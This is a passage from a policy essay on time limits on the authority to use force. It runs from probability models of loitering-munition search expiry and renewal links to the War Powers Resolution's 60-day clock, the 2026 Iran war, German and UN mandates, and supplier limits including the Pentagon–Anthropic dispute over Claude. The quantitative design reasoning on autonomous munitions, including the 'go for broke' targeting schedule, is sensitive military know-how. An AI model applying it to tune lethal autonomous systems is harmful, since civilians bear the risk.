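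| 8 hours | 98.2% | 3.52% | 94.7% | 9 |

Extending a munition's search brings diminishing returns, partly because the munition has probably already attacked. Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, found diminishing returns in every kind of search, including looking for a book on unsorted shelves. A person who scans 150 books a minute has a 63 per cent chance of finding the right one among 1,500 in ten minutes, and another ten minutes raises the chance only to 86 per cent.

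The other reason is that authority becomes less reliable with age. An attack one hour after launch has a 2 per cent chance of being late. After four hours the chance is 7.7 per cent, and after eight it is nearly 15 per cent.

These figures assume a single target in the box. Long limits are most useful, and most dangerous, when targets are scarce. With ten vehicles in the box, the munition would attack within an hour 99 times in 100, and the chance of a late attack would stay near 0.4 per cent even with an eight-hour limit.

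### Where to stop

The best expiry time depends on how bad a late attack is compared with how good a wanted one is. Call this ratio k. The munition should keep searching until the risk of a late attack, multiplied by k, outweighs the chance of a wanted one. That happens at:

T = ln(1 + 1/k) ÷ w

where ln is the natural logarithm. A commander who considers a late attack 12 times as bad as a wanted attack is good should choose four hours. If he considers it 100 times as bad, he should choose half an hour. If he expects to change his mind ten times as often, each limit should be a tenth as long.

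The formula does not include the search rate. A better camera makes wanted and late attacks more likely in the same proportion at any given moment, so it is no reason to change the limit. The formula also omits the munition's price, and that price is a reason to search longer if the munition destroys itself at the end anyway.

A smaller search area can make up for a shorter time limit. Suppose the commander knows which quarter of the box the vehicle is in. Ignoring the safety margin inside the fence, the munition can search that quarter four times as fast as the whole box, so one hour there gives it the same 86.5 per cent chance of an attack as four hours over all of it. The chance of a late attack falls from 2.33 to 0.59 per cent. But if he is only 70 per cent sure of the quarter, the chance of a wanted attack falls to about 60 per cent.

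### The lives an aborted attack costs

A commander can object that ending an attack too early can also get people killed, because the target may go on to kill his own soldiers. Suppose the vehicle is a rocket launcher that will kill two of them, on average, before something else destroys it. In every 100 missions, cutting the limit from four hours to two prevents 1.3 late attacks but also 22 wanted ones, so 44 more soldiers die. The shorter limit saves lives overall only if a late attack kills more than about 34 people on average.

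A late attack on a launcher and its crew would normally kill far fewer people than that. But if one late attack in 100 broke a ceasefire and the renewed fighting killed 5,000 people, late attacks would cause an average of at least 50 deaths each, and the shorter limit would be better. The choice depends on the probability of a rare event, which nobody knows well, so a commander and the government negotiating the ceasefire may reasonably want different limits.

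A commander can also argue that a longer limit lets him use fewer soldiers. Schulz (2003) states in *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory* that autonomous aircraft reduce the number of combat forces a commander must send. If the munition stops searching after an hour, he may have to send a patrol instead.

Some designers have already accepted short search times, though for other reasons. Schulz describes a planned US Army loitering munition, the LAM, that could cruise for 45 minutes. At the search rate in the example, the LAM would have a 31 per cent chance of attacking and a 0.2 per cent chance of attacking late.

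### Renewal over a good link and a bad one

The commander could instead split the four hours in half, add a receiver to the munition, and send a renewal at the two-hour mark if he still wants the attack. If no renewal arrives, the search ends. The last row shows the opposite rule, in which the munition keeps searching unless a recall order arrives then.

| Arrangement | Any attack | Late attack | Wanted attack |
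|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours without contact | 86.5% | 2.33% | 84.1% |
| Renewal, contact certain | 85.6% | 1.41% | 84.1% |
| Renewal, contact half the time | 74.4% | 1.23% | 73.2% |
| Renewal, contact never | 63.2% | 1.04% | 62.2% |
| Recall order, contact half the time | 86.0% | 1.87% | 84.1% |

With a perfect link, renewal prevents about two in five late attacks and no wanted ones. If the link works half the time, renewal prevents slightly more late attacks but also 11 wanted attacks in every 100 missions. More frequent renewal widens the gap. Hourly renewal over a perfect link cuts late attacks to 0.77 per cent and still prevents no wanted ones, but over a link that works half the time, only 55 wanted attacks take place in every 100 missions.

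The choice between renewal and recall matters only when the message doesn't get through. In that case, letting the munition continue for the second two hours produces 17 wanted attacks for each late one. A commander whose k is below 17 should let it continue, and one whose k is higher should make it stop.

This assumes that silence is unrelated to what the commander or the enemy wants, but an enemy can cause it by jamming. Repeated attempts help against random failures, because six independent attempts that each work half the time will succeed at least once about 98% of the time, but they do little against a jammer that blocks all six. Where jamming is as heavy as it is near many targets in Ukraine, even assuming that half of attempts work may be optimistic.

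The commander can avoid relying on the link by launching a second munition. The first expires after two hours, and the crew launches another only if the attack is still wanted. The order to renew the attack then goes to the crew at the launch site, who are much easier to reach than a munition over enemy territory. This gives the same result as a perfect link, apart from the time the second munition spends flying to the box, and uses about 35 more munitions in every 100 missions. The crew must also find out whether the first munition hit anything, or they will waste more munitions. *Search in Random Media with Lévy Flights* (Gelenbe, 2013) analyses searches like this, in which an organiser aborts a searcher after a set time and later replaces it.

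### What the model leaves out

The model treats each mission separately, but a commander who withdraws authority withdraws it from every munition in the air. If he has sent ten, each with its own target to find, the average number of late attacks is 0.23 per mission. These attacks are concentrated in the eight missions out of 100 in which he changes his mind within four hours. About three munitions attack late in each of those missions, and the other side is less likely to accept three late attacks as an accident than one.

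Changes of mind also cluster around ceasefires and deadlines, whereas the model spreads them evenly over time. Suppose the munition takes off at noon and there is an even chance that a ceasefire will begin at three. Ignoring other reasons to stop, a four-hour limit carries a 4.4 per cent risk of an attack after the ceasefire begins. Ending the search at three removes that risk but loses 4.4 wanted attacks in every 100 missions, or one for each unwanted attack prevented. In the original model, shortening the limit from four hours to two lost 17 wanted attacks for each unwanted one prevented. A commander who knows when a decision is due should therefore set the search to expire then, even if he allows much longer searches on other days.

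The model also leaves out an enemy who adapts. If the enemy hides until the munition expires, the search rate falls towards zero and the table overstates what a short limit can achieve. Morse wrote in 1974 that the theory of searching for an active evader was only beginning, and later work covers some of the problem. *Multi-Agent Search for a Moving and Camouflaging Target* (2023) gives an example in which five searchers with limited endurance look for a target that moves towards them. Most do better to wait before starting, even though the target's position becomes less certain while they wait, because an early start uses up endurance on travel. A commander with a short limit has another reason to wait, since he can still cancel an attack while the munition is on the ground.

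Finally, the munition in the model never attacks the wrong object. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) calculates what happens when it can. The munition in that paper makes a single sweep over an area with one target and an average of 25 false targets, and it can attack only once. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques) reports that this single-attack limit strongly affects results where there are several targets and false targets.

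When the weapon is set to make a hit on the real target most likely, it attacks that target 53.5 per cent of the time and a false one 31.8 per cent. If the designer caps false attacks at 20 per cent, the weapon must be more selective, and it attacks the real target only 48.3 per cent of the time. In every 100 uses, the cap prevents about 12 attacks on false targets and loses about five on the real one. A stricter standard of recognition thus limits false attacks with a much smaller loss of attacks on the real target than a shorter search does, although it does little to prevent late attacks.

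Kish and colleagues take the flight time as given, but one of their results bears on expiry times. If the munition can change its standard for attacking during the flight and false attacks are not capped, the best schedule lowers the standard steadily. Shortly before the end, the munition attacks any object it encounters, which they call "go for broke", because it is about to be lost anyway and a doubtful target is worth more than none. If a designer maximises hits alone, an expiry time can therefore make the last minutes of a search the most dangerous for civilians. Tightening the cap on false attacks brings the schedule closer to a constant standard. This loses little in their example, where varying the standard improved the chance of hitting the target by at most 3.4 per cent.

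## Time limits on political authority to use force

A commander's authority to launch a munition comes from a government, and the government's own authority to fight may have an end date. Suppose a parliament lets its forces fight until midnight on 31 March, and at 10 p.m. that day a crew launches a munition that can operate for four hours. The munition could attack for two hours after the mandate ended, so the crew would have to set it to expire at midnight.

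A legislature can write an end date into a law as easily as a crew can set a timer, but the date ends the fighting only if the people who control the forces accept that it has arrived and obey it.

### The 60-day clock

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in November 1973 to regain some control over wars after Vietnam. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) explains that a president who sends forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, must report to Congress within 48 hours. He must then stop using those forces within 60 days unless Congress declares war, authorises the action, extends the period by law, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the United States. He can add up to 30 days by certifying that the troops' safety requires them to keep fighting while they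 withdraw.

The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit starts when the president reports to Congress or when his report is due, whichever is earlier, so he cannot delay it by failing to report. If he takes the full 48 hours allowed for reporting, he has 62 days in total. Congress does not have to act to end the operation, because the president's authority expires unless Congress renews it.

The law also lets Congress order a withdrawal at any time by a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in both chambers and does not go to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a similar provision in an unrelated law, and most lawyers doubt that a president has to obey such an order. Congress responded by creating a fast procedure for joint resolutions, which the president can veto. Opponents of a war therefore need two thirds of both chambers to stop it by vote over a veto, and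 the 60-day limit is the only part of the law that could stop it without that majority.

Often nobody outside the White House can tell whether the clock is running. The president must also report when he sends combat-equipped forces into another country or substantially enlarges a force already there, but those reports do not start the clock. Bridgeman (2020), in *War Powers Resolution Reporting*, examined all 105 unclassified 48-hour reports up to the end of 2019 and judged that 38 had started it. Only one of them cited the clause that does so. President Ford sent that report in 1975, when the operation to rescue the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship Cambodia had seized, was already over.

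Seventeen of the 38 actions lasted only a day or two, so they ended before their deadlines. For 19 of the others, the president estimated only that the operation would last until it achieved its purpose. The next report is not due for six months, which is four months after the deadline for ending the fighting.

### Kosovo, Libya and the boat strikes

Four operations passed the 60-day point in ways that show how presidents have dealt with it:

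| Operation | First attack | 60 days ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | 24 March 1999 | 25 May 1999 | Bombing continued until 10 June |
| Libya | 19 March 2011 | 20 May 2011 | Operation continued until 31 October |
| Boat strikes | 2 September 2025 | About 3 November 2025 | Strikes continued into 2026 |
| Iran | 28 February 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Blockade continued, and air strikes resumed on 7 July |

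In Kosovo, NATO stopped bombing 16 days after the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. President Clinton could have used the 30-day extension, but only by certifying that American forces were on their way out. Congress had acted inconsistently. In April 1999 a resolution supporting the air war failed in the House on a 213 to 213 tie, but the House also rejected an order to withdraw. In May both chambers voted to fund the campaign. The Justice Department later argued that this funding amounted to authorisation, although the War Powers Resolution forbids inferring authorisation from a law that does not expressly give it. Members of Congress sued, but the courts dismissed the case because the members lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim.

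President Obama's lawyers relied on the meaning of "hostilities", which the law does not define. The House committee that drafted the law wrote in 1973 that the word covers a confrontation in which nobody has yet fired but there is a clear danger of armed conflict. Two years later, the State Department told Congress that "hostilities" meant units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire". Under the narrower definition, an air force that bombs an enemy who cannot shoot back may not be in hostilities.

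Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) lists the four reasons the Obama administration gave in 2011: American forces were playing a limited, supporting role, they faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the strikes were limited. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice presidents normally follow, disagreed. The House refused either to authorise the operation or to cut off its funding. Members of Congress sued again and lost again on standing.

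The Trump administration went further in November 2025, when its strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs reached 60 days. An unnamed official told The Washington Post that even the broadest reading of the law covers only operations that put American service members in harm's way. Drones launched from distant ships carried out most of the strikes, so the boats' crews could not hit back. Just Security argues that the administration had reported the same kind of strike in September, which made sense only if it considered the strikes hostilities.

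This argument would weaken the limit more than the other arguments would, because it depends on the weapon. If only danger to the attacker's own troops counts, using uncrewed weapons never starts the clock. The loitering munition in the running example could destroy a vehicle every day for a year without using any of the 60 days.

### The war with Iran

Trump reported the attack on Iran on 2 March 2026, so the 60-day deadline fell on 1 May. On 30 April his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire" (CBS News, *Senate rejects Democrats' 6th Iran war powers resolution ahead of 60-day deadline*). On 1 May Trump wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since he ordered a ceasefire on 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated" (Roll Call, *Hostilities with Iran terminated, Trump says in war powers letter*, 2026).

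During that ceasefire, American forces began blockading Iranian ports on 13 April. On 19 April a destroyer disabled an Iranian ship, which Marines then boarded and seized. Trump's sentence may be literally true if the ship did not shoot back. But blockades work by threatening force, and the 1973 committee report covers such threats. *Letter to OLC* (2026), from Senator Kelly's office, made the same point to the Office of Legal Counsel in June. The sentence was out of date by 5 May, when the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire.

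If a halt in fighting pauses the 60-day clock, the remaining days carry over when fighting resumes; if it stops the clock, a new 60 days begins. The clock had run for 36 days by 7 April, so a pause would have left 24 days when American strikes resumed on 7 July, after Iran hit commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Trump's letter notifying Congress was dated 10 July, according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026), and it opened a new 60-day window, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026).

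| Effect of the ceasefire on the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|
| None | 1 May |
| Pauses it until the strikes resume | 31 July |
| Ends it, so that the July letter starts a new one | About 8 September |

The war outlasted all three dates, and Congress had not authorised it by any of them.

Earlier presidents had also restarted the clock. During the Tanker War of 1987–1988, when American warships protected oil tankers in the Persian Gulf, President Reagan reported six clashes with Iran over almost ten months as separate events. In the last three reports, he added that he regarded the incident as closed. President Biden did much the same with strikes on Iran-backed militias. This approach is reasonable for two unrelated raids but much less so for one war with a pause in it, since a president who can declare each round of fighting closed never reaches day 60. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the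 Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, points out that earlier administrations at least filed a new report after each incident, while this one, as far as the public knew in May, had filed none for the blockade or the seizure of the ship.

By late November members of Congress had introduced 39 resolutions on Iran and forced votes on 15, according to a War on the Rocks article that Lebanon24 summarised. On 23 June the Senate voted 50 to 48 for a concurrent resolution that the House had already passed. Khaleej Times' *US Senate passes war powers resolution to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump* (2026) calls this the first time since 1973 that both chambers had directed a president to withdraw forces. That is true only of concurrent resolutions, because both chambers also passed joint resolutions on Yemen in 2019 and on Iran in 2020, which Trump vetoed. On 24 June the Senate rejected a binding version.

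The deadline changed some votes. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, switched sides on 30 April, saying explicitly that the war would be unlawful after 60 days. Her colleague Thom Tillis voted against the resolution in July. He argued that the clock had started only that month and that the president would need authorisation once it ran out, according to IBTimes UK's *The Clock Is Ticking*. In mid-September the House voted 220 to 204 for withdrawal, with seven Republicans in favour, up from four in earlier votes, Mediafax's *Deputații americani votează pentru retragerea trupelor SUA din confruntările cu Iranul* reports. On 24 September, after the new deadline had passed, Tillis voted for a resolution in the Senate. It failed 49 to 50, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026). One more vote would have moved it forward, but the president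 would almost certainly have vetoed it, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate.

The courts have yet to decide. On the day of that vote, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026) reported that the advocacy group NIAC Action had sued to have the war declared unconstitutional. Eight Iranians who had lost relatives joined the suit in November, and in December the plaintiffs asked a federal court in Washington to rule without a trial, according to Common Dreams' *In 'Pioneering' Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court*. Anderson thinks service members endangered by the war would have the strongest claim to standing, but they have careers to protect. The December motion rests on Congress's constitutional power to declare war, so a victory might not settle whether a court would enforce the 60-day limit.

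Anderson nevertheless argues that the limit has some effect, because presidents adjust their operations to look as if they comply. Trump told Congress on the exact day of the deadline that the hostilities were over, which he would hardly have needed to do if he thought the law meaningless. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows how the administration would have fought without the law, and Trump had other reasons to want a ceasefire, including the war's cost and unpopularity.

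### Authority without an end date

The clock does not apply if Congress has authorised the fighting, and most American authorisations have no end date. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress let the president use force against anyone he determined had planned or aided the attacks, or had harboured those who did. The law set no limit on time or area. Bridgeman notes that presidents have since used it to justify force in Yemen and Somalia, and against armed groups that did not exist in 2001.

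The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force also gives presidents a way to continue operations when the 60-day limit is about to expire. In August and September 2014, President Obama sent Congress six reports on air strikes against the Islamic State in Iraq. In the last, about two weeks before the first 60 days ended, he switched to the 2001 law as his legal basis.

Presidents can also use old authorisations for new purposes. In January 1991 Congress authorised the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, which was over within weeks, and in October 2002 it authorised the invasion of Iraq. Trump cited the 2002 law in 2020 to justify killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, almost 17 years after American troops had toppled the Iraqi government the law targeted. Congress repealed both laws in December 2025, so Trump could not cite either when the war with Iran began ten weeks later.

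Congress has occasionally put an end date on its permission to use force. In October 1983 it authorised American marines to stay in Lebanon for 18 months. A lorry bomb killed 241 American service members there less than two weeks later, and Reagan pulled the marines out early the next year, long before the authority ran out.

### German and United Nations mandates

Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that armed deployments abroad need the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. In almost every case, the Bundestag must vote before the deployment begins. Under a 2005 law, the government's request must state the task, the area, the maximum number of soldiers, the expected cost and the planned duration, which is usually a year or less. The Bundestag can accept or reject a request but cannot amend it. It can also recall the troops before the mandate ends.

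The Bundestag is not known to have rejected any request, but the mandates it approved changed over time. The ceiling for German troops in the NATO force in Afghanistan fell from 5,350 in 2010 to 4,900 in 2012, 4,400 in 2013 and 3,300 in 2014. NATO was winding down the whole mission, which explains much of the fall, but each vote turned a general promise to leave into a legal limit on troop numbers.

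German governments also avoid seeking approval that parliament might refuse. In a parliamentary system the governing parties normally hold a majority, and a defeat over a war could bring the government down. In November 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder tied the vote on joining the American campaign against terrorism to a vote of confidence and narrowly won. A perfect record of approval may therefore reflect bargaining before the vote as much as parliament's indifference.

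German troops left Afghanistan in June 2021, seven months before their last mandate expired, because the United States was leaving. When Kabul fell in August, the government sent paratroopers to fly people out, and the Bundestag approved the mission on 25 August, a day before the German airlift ended. The 2005 law lets the government deploy troops before a vote in an emergency, so even under this strict system a short operation can end before the Bundestag votes.

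The United Nations Security Council usually gives peacekeeping missions mandates of six months or a year. A renewal needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The Council renews most missions many times. It has renewed the force in Cyprus more than a hundred times since creating it in 1964. In August 2025 it renewed the 47-year-old force in southern Lebanon until the end of 2026, for what it said was the last time.

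A permanent member of the UN Security Council can use its veto to end a mission whose mandate needs renewal, or to prolong one whose mandate continues by default. In February 1999 China vetoed the renewal of the UN force in Macedonia, which had just recognised Taiwan, and the force's mandate ended within days. In June the Council set up missions in neighbouring Kosovo for 12 months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Russia has objected to much of what happened in Kosovo, but it cannot end the mandate because the Western permanent members could veto any attempt, and the NATO-led force is still there.

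The UN Security Council set no end date when it authorised force against Iraq in November 1990. American and British lawyers relied on that authorisation in 2003 to justify invading Iraq.

### Emergencies and surveillance powers

Other powers with expiry dates have been renewed many more times than authority to wage war. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice that it continues. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and his successors have renewed it more than 40 times. Presidents have declared over 80 emergencies under the law, and about half were still in force in 2025. The president can renew an emergency with a single signature, so the expiry date doesn't force a vote or a debate. Congress can end an emergency, but since 1985 this has required a law, which the president can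 veto. Trump vetoed one such attempt in 2019.

Expiry dates required Congress to vote again on parts of the Patriot Act, which it passed in October 2001 to give investigators wider surveillance powers. Sixteen sections were to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent and set a new expiry date for the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and orders for business records. It had renewed those two nine times by the end of 2019.

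For most of that time the votes were poorly informed. The government was using the business-records section to collect the phone records of almost everyone in the United States, which the public did not learn until Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. The Senate could not agree on a renewal before the next expiry date, 1 June 2015, so the powers lapsed for a day, and the law that restored them ended the bulk collection. In March 2020 the two chambers failed to agree on another renewal, and the powers lapsed again. They have not returned, although investigators may still use them in cases that began earlier.

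Britain's experience was less encouraging. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, days after bombings in Birmingham killed 21 people. Successive versions remained in force until 2001, when a permanent law replaced them.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 2004 to make each renewal harder than the one before. After a terrorist attack, the president could use emergency powers alone for a week or two. A simple majority of Congress could then extend them for two months, a 60 per cent majority for another two, and a 70 per cent majority for two more. Every later extension would need 80 per cent. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension of a state of emergency needs a simple majority and each later one needs 60 per cent.

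If 65 per cent of legislators support a measure and none of them change their votes, it passes the first two votes and fails the third, after a little over four months. The Patriot Act would have had trouble under such a rule. In May 2011, almost ten years after the law passed, the House renewed its expiring powers by 250 to 153, or 62 per cent.

Ackerman's proposal suits the problem of lock-in because authority becomes less reliable with age, as it did in the search model. Under his proposal, renewal requires more agreement as time passes since the original decision, whereas a fixed majority rule requires the same agreement for the tenth renewal as for the first.

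A small minority could end powers that the country still needs. At the 80 per cent stage, 21 of 100 senators would be enough, and they could demand unrelated favours for their votes. Ackerman did not design the scheme for war, where the danger is greater because an enemy who knew that the threshold would rise in two months would have good reason to hold out.

David Cole, a law professor at Georgetown, objected on different grounds. Ackerman would have let the government detain people for a short period without evidence against them, and Cole thought that was wrong no matter how many legislators agreed or how soon it ended. An expiry date limits how long a government uses a power, but it can also make legislators more willing to grant one they should refuse.

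The Iran war suggests a further weakness in Ackerman's scheme. A higher voting threshold matters only if the government accepts that a vote is due. A president who can call a ceasefire the end of one war, and new strikes the start of another, would return to the lowest threshold each time. The scheme would need someone other than the president to decide whether an emergency was new.

### When an expiry date ends authority

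The renewal records differ mainly according to who has to agree:

| Authority | Who must act to continue it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| US national emergency over Iran | The president | Renewed every year since 1979 |
| Two Patriot Act powers | Both chambers and the president | Nine renewals, a one-day lapse in 2015 and a lasting one in 2020 |
| German deployments | A majority of the Bundestag | No known refusal, but some smaller mandates |
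| UN missions with end dates | Nine Council members, with no veto | Usually renewed, with vetoes ending missions in Macedonia in 1999 and Georgia in 2009 |
| US operations under the 60-day clock | Congress | Four continued past the date without express authorisation |

Repeated renewals do not prove that an expiry date is useless, because the authority may still have been wanted each time. An authority that lapsed might also have ended without the date. China could not have ended the Macedonian mission without an expiry date, so the date clearly mattered there. Germany would have withdrawn from Afghanistan in 2021 even if its mandate had no expiry date. The 2015 lapse in the Patriot Act followed a public scandal, but the expiry date forced Congress to act on the scandal within a fixed time.

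The Patriot Act powers lapsed in practice as well as on paper. Investigators had to apply to a special court for business records, and its judges could not approve new applications under an expired section, so someone outside the executive branch checked the date every time. No judge checks whether the 60-day limit has passed before an air strike. When the 60 days ended in May 2026, the president decided whether the limit had been reached, and his own officials carried out his decision.

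The closest equivalent in war is the limit on funding. The American constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, and officials who spend money that Congress has not provided break the law. Funding therefore expires unless a majority renews it, and a president cannot veto a refusal to pass a bill. After 18 American soldiers died in Mogadishu in October 1993, Clinton promised to withdraw from Somalia by 31 March 1994. Congress then made his deadline binding by cutting off money for combat operations there after that date, and the troops left a few days before it.

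The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the war with Iran cost about $38 billion up to 1 August, and Republicans have sought up to $73 billion more for it, according to Mediafax. Funding for most federal agencies runs out on 11 December 2026, and some Democrats want to refuse an extension that lets the war continue, which could shut down much of the government. Rosa DeLauro, who will chair the House committee that controls spending when Democrats take over in January, supports cutting off money for the war but has indicated that she opposes using the extension to do it, according to CBS News' *Democrats want to force Trump to end the Iran war*. She told reporters that Americans may not believe that shutting down the government would end the war.

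## Whether limits bind the commander who sets and renews them

The 60-day limit on the war with Iran ran out in May 2026, and the president himself judged whether it had. The commander in the running example is in much the same position if he chooses when his munition expires, can extend that time, and commands the crew that sets the clock.

Every built-in limit involves three roles: setting it, renewing or lifting it, and enforcing it. In the original example, the commander set a four-hour limit, nobody could renew it because the munition had no radio link, and an onboard clock enforced it. If the limit is only an instruction to the launch crew, the crew enforces it, and the crew obeys the commander.

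### Four cases of lock-in

Suppose now that the munition has a receiver and enough fuel to search for longer, and that its search ends at four o'clock unless it receives a renewal. The table shows how this limit works in each case of lock-in.

| What happens at one o'clock | If the commander alone can renew | If someone else must also agree |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances replace the enemy vehicles | Search ends at four, unless he renews on old information | A second person may notice the change |
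| He agrees to a ceasefire | Search ends at four | No difference |
| A successor takes over | Search ends at four, if only the successor can now renew | No difference |
| He wants the attack to outlast his post | Search ends when he chooses | Search ends when the other person refuses |

In the first two cases the commander would stop the attack if he knew the facts and could reach the munition, so even a limit he controls is useful.

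The third case depends on whether the power to renew belongs to the post or to the person. If the old commander keeps the renewal code, he can extend the search after losing his post. Cancelling the code on a munition in flight requires a message, which may not arrive. A safer design would give each code its own expiry time, such as the end of the commander's shift.

In the fourth case, the limit does little to prevent an attack after the commander loses his post. At the search rate used earlier, a munition launched at noon with a four-hour limit has a 47 per cent chance of attacking after he loses his post at one o'clock. If he sets the limit at ten hours, the chance is 60 per cent. If a rule made by someone else capped searches at one hour unless renewed, the chance would be zero, provided that he could no longer renew the search.

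A renewable limit restrains the commander least while the link works, because he can renew the search or launch a replacement every four hours. Ninety such decisions would keep the box under attack for 15 days. Each decision gives him a reason to look at fresh information, but nobody can overrule him.

### Codes held higher up

The best-known limit that a weapon's crew cannot lift is the permissive action link, a coded lock that blocks a nuclear weapon's arming circuit until someone enters the right code. The crew does not have the code until the president authorises an attack and higher command releases it. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. Later types disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

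If a nuclear weapon stays locked until superiors send a code, an officer cannot start a nuclear war alone. But an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing the people who hold the codes. Britain's missile submarines have no such lock, so a crew could still fire after an attack had destroyed the government, though it could also fire without authorization.

The people responsible for a lock can also weaken it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the US Air Force kept the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros into the 1970s so that the codes would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

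None of these locks restrains the top commander. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, and the codes go out on his authority.

### Rules that their makers can lift

In its directive on autonomous weapons, the US Department of Defense requires the weapons to keep to the intended time and area. The department's own officials review designs against this rule, and its Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The four officials who may request a waiver are the same four who carry out the reviews, so if one of them doubts a design, another can ask the Deputy Secretary to waive its review.

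The main rule still applies under a waiver, but no senior official has to verify that the design follows the rule. The directive does not limit how long a waiver can last.

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, now requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any waiver. He must give the reason, describe the weapon and say how long he expects the waiver to last. The committees cannot block the waiver, and in 30 days a unit could fly 180 four-hour searches one after another.

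The duty also applies to any successor to the directive, so renaming the document would not avoid it. But if a new version dropped the senior review, there would be no waiver to report under this law. An earlier law partly covers that gap by requiring the secretary to tell the committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The committees may therefore learn of the revision President Trump ordered in June 2026 before the public does.

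Limits enforced inside a department also depend on the staff the department chooses to employ. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that four of the officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

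The survey is weak evidence about compliance with the directive because the sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a non-binding memo. It is better evidence that an internal limit can lose its effect without anyone repealing it.

Presidents have also kept a rule while changing where it applies. In May 2013 President Obama issued guidance on drone strikes and other counterterrorism operations outside "areas of active hostilities". It required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be killed or injured. Inside such areas, the looser rules of ordinary warfare applied.

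The phrase "areas of active hostilities" has no fixed meaning in the law of war, and the executive branch decided which places it covered. By 2016 the list was Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and that year President Obama added the area around the Libyan city of Sirte for a campaign there. In 2017 President Trump added parts of Yemen and, for at least 180 days, parts of Somalia. Officers planning strikes still had to follow the 2013 standard wherever it applied, but the president could exempt a place by designating it an area of active hostilities. Similarly, a commander could comply with his geofence while redrawing it each morning.

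### Limits set by a supplier

A supplier is outside the buyer's chain of command, so it can impose limits that the buyer's commanders would lift if they could. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2022 that the Pentagon had secretly modified the HIMARS rocket launchers it sent to Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles into Russia. Washington feared that such strikes would widen the war. It supplied long-range missiles in 2023 but did not allow Ukraine to fire them into Russia until November 2024. Ukraine had asked for both the missiles and the permission long before Washington agreed.

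A company can have the same power. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea so that uncrewed boats could attack the Russian fleet. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused and later said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. For boats steered through Starlink, the edge of its coverage worked as a geofence that Ukraine could not move.

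Both limits worked, but they enforced the supplier's judgment of the risks. Unlike Musk, whom no voters had chosen, the American government at least answers to its own voters for such decisions.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute concerned whether an AI company should have any such power over American forces. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The company's terms for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked it to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

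The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label the same day.

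The restrictions on Claude were much weaker than those on the HIMARS launchers. According to the court, the restrictions on Claude existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what military users asked the model, and could not change it or shut it down once it was on the department's systems. Anthropic had helped set the restrictions and could grant exceptions, but the department enforced them.

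Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo that the company might disable the model or alter its behaviour during an operation. He also claimed Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. In a later statement to the court, he based this claim on a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception.

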